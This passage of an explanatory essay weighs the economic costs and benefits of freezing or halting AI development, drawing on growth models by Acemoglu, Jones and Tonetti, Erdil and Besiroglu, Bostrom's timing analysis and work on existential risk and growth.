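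Barnett also questions whether the dangers of AI justify an exception. Farming brought war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, and it destroyed the world hunter-gatherers knew, but he is glad people adopted it. He expects most of the valuable events of the future to happen among digital minds, and thinks that caring only about humans may one day look as narrow as caring only about one tribe. He predicts that people and AI will live together peacefully. His point about growth depends only on the economics, so someone can accept it and reject all of this. One reader agreed with a fair amount of the post but saw little in it that counted against slowing AI down.

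### Freezing AI or withdrawing it

A halt can stop AI from improving or take away systems that people already use. The difference is easier to see if growth is split into three parts:

growth = growth from other sources + growth from spreading existing AI + growth from new AI capability

A freeze removes only the last part. Companies can keep fitting today's models into their work for years, although this growth eventually runs out. Withdrawing the models also removes the second part and causes an immediate loss. If existing AI accounted for 4% of a country's output, withdrawing it could shrink the economy by up to 4% until people found other ways to do the work. Most proposals are for a freeze, though the Sanders and Casar bill, read literally, would withdraw the best current models.

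How much a freeze costs depends on how much growth new AI capability is supplying when it begins. The table compares an early freeze with a late one, using invented figures:

| | Early freeze | Late freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth before the freeze | 2% | 20% |
| Part supplied by new AI capability | 0.5 points | 18 points |
| Yearly growth after the freeze | 1.5% | 2% |
| Size of the economy after ten years without a freeze | 1.22 times | 6.2 times |
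| Size after ten years with a freeze | 1.16 times | 1.22 times |

After ten years, the early freeze leaves people about 5% poorer than they would have been, and the late one about 80% poorer. Barnett's argument is therefore weak for the early freeze and very strong for the late one. Even the late freeze would not halt technology, because growth would still be 2%, which is what Americans are used to. But companies and governments that had borrowed expecting 20% growth would have serious trouble repaying their debts.

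A permanent early freeze would sacrifice more growth than the table suggests, because people would also lose any faster growth that better AI would have brought later. They would hardly notice this loss, since they would never have experienced that growth. The figures also treat the sources of growth as separate. Inventors might replace some of the lost growth by improving conventional machines, as they did when cotton or farm workers became scarce. But a chemist who relied on AI for every experiment might invent less without better models.

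In the discussion under Barnett's post, the same reader predicted that growth would rise well above 5% a year even if AI stopped becoming more intelligent in 2027, mainly because companies would put existing AI into robots. The reader thought that current models were already intelligent enough for a fair amount of manual work, and that the remaining work was fairly ordinary engineering, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making their chips use less energy. The reader expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause.

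Barnett was confident that this would not happen by 2030 in either case. He also pointed out that most proposed pauses would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot developers need too. He accepted that robotics would suffer less than language models, because it is limited more by data than by computing power. But developers produce much of that data in simulations, which also need chips.

He is right about the chips, but his objection applies much more to some halts than to others. A cap on the largest training runs would leave robot makers free to buy chips for simulations, while a limit on chip production would raise their costs. Current general models can already control a simulated humanoid, but they fail too often for factory work. The reader's forecast therefore depends on engineers making them reliable without a better underlying model.

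### Why growth forecasts differ

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from almost none to the economy doubling every few years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces this range to different assumptions about factors such as how many tasks AI can do, how much those tasks depend on other tasks and how quickly businesses reorganise.

Acemoglu, whose work on automation appeared earlier, made one of the lowest forecasts. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a simple rule:

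productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of tasks over ten years and cut their cost by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year. This method is sound for small changes, but the result depends on the inputs, and Acemoglu's came from studies of much weaker models than today's. If AI affected 20% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the gain would be 6%. The estimate also leaves out any effect of AI on scientific discovery, so it is little help in judging how far other research depends on AI.

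The models behind Barnett's argument assume that AI can do nearly everything workers do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that an economy can build more machines by saving and investing, but it cannot manufacture more people. If AI can replace workers, the economy can build more workers too. More AI workers produce more output, which pays for still more AI workers and for research that makes all of them more productive.

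At 2023 prices, about $15,000 of chips provides as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. If software as efficient as the brain could do an average American worker's job on that hardware, and society invested at least 20% of its output, a rough calculation suggests that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year even without any new technology. Many Western countries have saved at least 20% of their output in the past.

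Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of this century. Barnett writes with much more certainty. They list regulation and shortages of land and energy among the things that might prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold growth back for long, because it would need lasting cooperation between countries while AI became cheaper to train.

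### Work that AI cannot speed up

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) explains why automating most work might still have limited effects. Growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". For example, if AI made building designs free and instant, a building would still take months to put up because somebody would have to pour the concrete.

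The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. It is zero if the two must always go together in fixed proportions. With two equally important kinds of work and an elasticity of one half, total output is:

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ A + ½ ÷ B)

Here A and B are the amounts of each kind of work. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI raises A to 10 while B stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. Raising A to 100 gives 1.98. Even unlimited AI designs would at most double what the economy produces, as long as nobody could speed up construction.

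Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general version:

output after automation ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) to the power *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

In this formula *s* is the share of the economy that AI automates with unlimited productivity, and *e* is the elasticity.

| Share automated | Elasticity ¼ | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
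| All mental work, a third of the economy | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of the economy | 1.26 times | 2 times | 8 times |

With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only 18% even if AI could do all mental work without limit. At an elasticity of one or more, the gain would be infinite. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which AI does half the work, so economists have to guess it, and the table mainly shows how much the result depends on their guess.

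In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines also take over more tasks over time, including research tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster scenario, income eventually becomes infinite unless people always have to do some essential task.

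They come closest to testing Barnett's comparison when they ask what would have happened if Americans had frozen automation in 1950. In this scenario, engineers keep improving the machines of 1950, but machines never take over another task from people. About 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. With a lower elasticity the loss is 57%, and with a higher one productivity falls outright. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

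Their result is good support for Barnett's claim that growth depends on giving machines new tasks. But a freeze on AI would not freeze all automation. Combine harvesters, welding robots and ordinary software took over many tasks without general AI, and engineers could keep building machines like these. The loss would approach that of the 1950 case only if automating most of the tasks people still do requires more capable AI than exists today. Jones and Tonetti also note that a more recent freeze causes a smaller loss, because the losses have had less time to build up.

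Barnett's side can reasonably reply that the missing tasks may soon be automated too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects robots to do general manual work as well as people by about 2030. Once people no longer do the slow tasks, it hardly matters how much those tasks used to limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

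Both camps therefore expect explosive growth if machines can do everything, and little change while people still do many essential jobs. They disagree about how long people will keep doing those jobs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the gap to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The cautious forecasts look better for the next few years, because hospitals, building sites and courts change slowly. They are much less reliable for the 2040s, and a halt with no end date would have to last through those years.

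### What AI has contributed so far

AI has already changed some kinds of research, though general models account for only part of this change. They have advanced furthest in mathematics. In 2025, mathematicians working with OpenAI researchers published four new results they had reached with help from GPT-5, a general model. By February 2026, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) was reporting that AI systems had solved proofs at the frontier of the subject. Under a freeze, mathematicians could keep using these systems but would lose whatever the next generation could prove.

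Biology has depended more on specialised systems, of which AlphaFold is the best known. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, in 71 patients. The company had used specialised AI tools to identify the protein to target and to help design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and only longer trials can show whether the drug helps patients live longer. This work could have continued under a halt to frontier models. Patients' lungs would also have taken just as long to respond to the drug if the AI had been better.

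In engineering, the most useful results have come from general models that write and test programs. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws much faster than people could repair them. A freeze would affect engineers more than biologists, because better general models have quickly made engineers more productive.

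AI has also made some office work more productive. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an assistant built on a general language model helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced workers gained the most. The assistant used a model from before ChatGPT, so the study probably understates what a current one could do. The study also covers only one job, and resolving customers' problems faster does not necessarily help a company make better products.

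National figures are harder to interpret, partly because the historical data that Jones and Tonetti use end in 2023 at the latest, before most businesses had tried language models. Even a revolution in one industry can barely change the total, as software's 2% share shows. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, since people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

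Jones adds that bottlenecks may also speed up the harm, because a criminal can do great damage by using AI to break just one essential part of an economy, such as the financial system. If he is right, a short delay would reduce growth only slightly and might prevent much harm, provided people used the time to protect such parts.

### Weighing growth against extinction

A decision to delay also depends on how much danger people would accept in return for faster progress. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works this out for a society that can use AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes people richer but carries a small chance of extinction. They should carry on as long as:

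value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth from AI ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6. Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, and people should use AI. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and they should stop immediately.

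As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger house means less to them, while staying alive matters just as much. The left side therefore rises until it is no longer worth going on. How soon this happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption:

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
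| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

All three rows assume a risk of 1% a year, a figure that Jones says he made up. The model is useful because it shows that with a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption has only a limited value, so it cannot justify a large chance of death.

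The simple version also assumes that consumption stops growing once people stop using AI. This is the halt to all technology that Barnett fears, and assuming it overstates the benefit of AI if other fields keep improving. If other technology would have supplied two of the ten points of growth anyway, the right side of the comparison is 8 instead of 10. In the row for the most adventurous people, they should then stop after consumption has risen about sevenfold instead of 55-fold. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include growth from other sources and progress on safety during a pause. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and the new results include cases in which some pause is better than none.

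Jones makes an exception for medicine. If AI helps people live longer, they are weighing years of life gained against years of life put at risk, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In that case even cautious people might accept a large risk.

### Waiting for a cure

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases its whole case on that exception. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If the patient refuses, the disease will kill them.

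He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it at once gives a longer life on average if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

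Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In his basic model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level:

acceptable risk = (death rate now − death rate afterwards) ÷ (death rate now + rate at which the risk is falling)

The faster the risk is falling, the more each extra year of waiting achieves, and the lower the risk people should insist on. The table applies his formula, with a death rate of 2.5% a year now and 0.07% afterwards:

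| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| **Risk accepted at launch, after any wait** | **Up to 69%** | **Up to 19%** | **Up to 3.4%** |

The waits are short partly because people accept such high risks. In the middle column, they would launch a system with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. Many of the other assumptions Bostrom tests lengthen the wait. For instance, people may care less about the distant future, or value their next ten years more than ten years in the 25th century.

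His more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study. Under that assumption, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for a few months or years before full use. Stopping at today's level could therefore waste some of the delay, because researchers would not yet have that system to study. The plan works only if a developer can stop once it reaches AGI, and competition makes this doubtful.

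The most important limit on Bostrom's conclusion is moral, because he counts only people who are already alive. He did this to study one perspective at a time, and when readers questioned it, he replied that he would not argue that it was the correct view. If future generations count as well, extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives, and Bostrom found in earlier work that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

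Even people alive now would disagree about the best launch date. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Jones finds a similar division between the poor, for whom extra income matters a lot, and the rich. A government could not choose a single best date without deciding whose interests mattered most.

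Bostrom also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether people need superintelligence to live much longer. He accepts that an effective treatment for ageing from narrow AI or ordinary research would greatly increase how long it is worth waiting. If such a treatment were going to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks a delay of 50 years could lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten does now. By his reasoning, a halt that spared medical research would therefore lead to far fewer deaths than one that slowed all of biology. Nobody knows whether specialised tools can cure ageing, but a government planning a long halt would have good reason to spend heavily on finding out.

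He warns that a badly run pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development from companies to militaries, which would do more work on weapons under less public oversight. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because there would be a reason to wait a little longer at each deadline.

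Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman support a less abrupt form of caution. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* summarises their finding that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its makers don't bear all of them. Gradual adoption lets people learn about the harm before it spreads everywhere. It helps less if one system could cause an irreversible disaster before anyone learned of the danger.

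### The danger of standing still

Jones's simple model assumes that a world without AI has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological progress is dangerous if people already have technologies that could destroy them, such as nuclear weapons. Progress can lower the danger by producing defences sooner. It can also make people rich enough to spend more on safety, much as rich countries spend more on clean air.

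Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that better technology would remove the danger after a century. The total risk is then about 9.5%. If people stopped all technological progress and the danger never went away, the total risk would reach 50% after about 700 years and keep rising. If they moved through the dangerous period twice as fast, the total risk would fall to 4.9%, as long as the yearly risk stayed the same. If going faster doubled the yearly risk, the total would again be about 9.5%, because the danger would last half as long.

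This is a persuasive argument against stopping all technology, and so against Harris's first door, but it applies less well to a halt on AI alone. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, makes its claim about "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every kind of technology speeds up together. Under a halt to frontier AI, people could still develop vaccines, better sensors for detecting missile launches and safer reactors, and they would keep getting richer. If AI is itself the most dangerous technology, slowing it while the others catch up could reduce the total risk. Bostrom recommends this approach, which he calls differential technological development.

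The distinction holds only while other fields can advance without better AI. In the late-freeze example, growth falls from 20% to 2%, and a defence that would have taken five years might take decades. People would then be exposed for much longer to any dangers that earlier AI had created, such as cheap tools for designing viruses. An early halt mostly avoids this problem, because fewer of those dangers exist yet and other fields can still advance without better AI.

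Growing richer may not make the world as careful as Trammell and Aschenbrenner hope. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear losing to a rival, however much their people consume. The United States and the Soviet Union were far richer in 1960 than in 1940, and in that time they had built large nuclear arsenals. A richer government can spend more on safety, but it will spend the money on weapons instead if it thinks a rival is about to get ahead.
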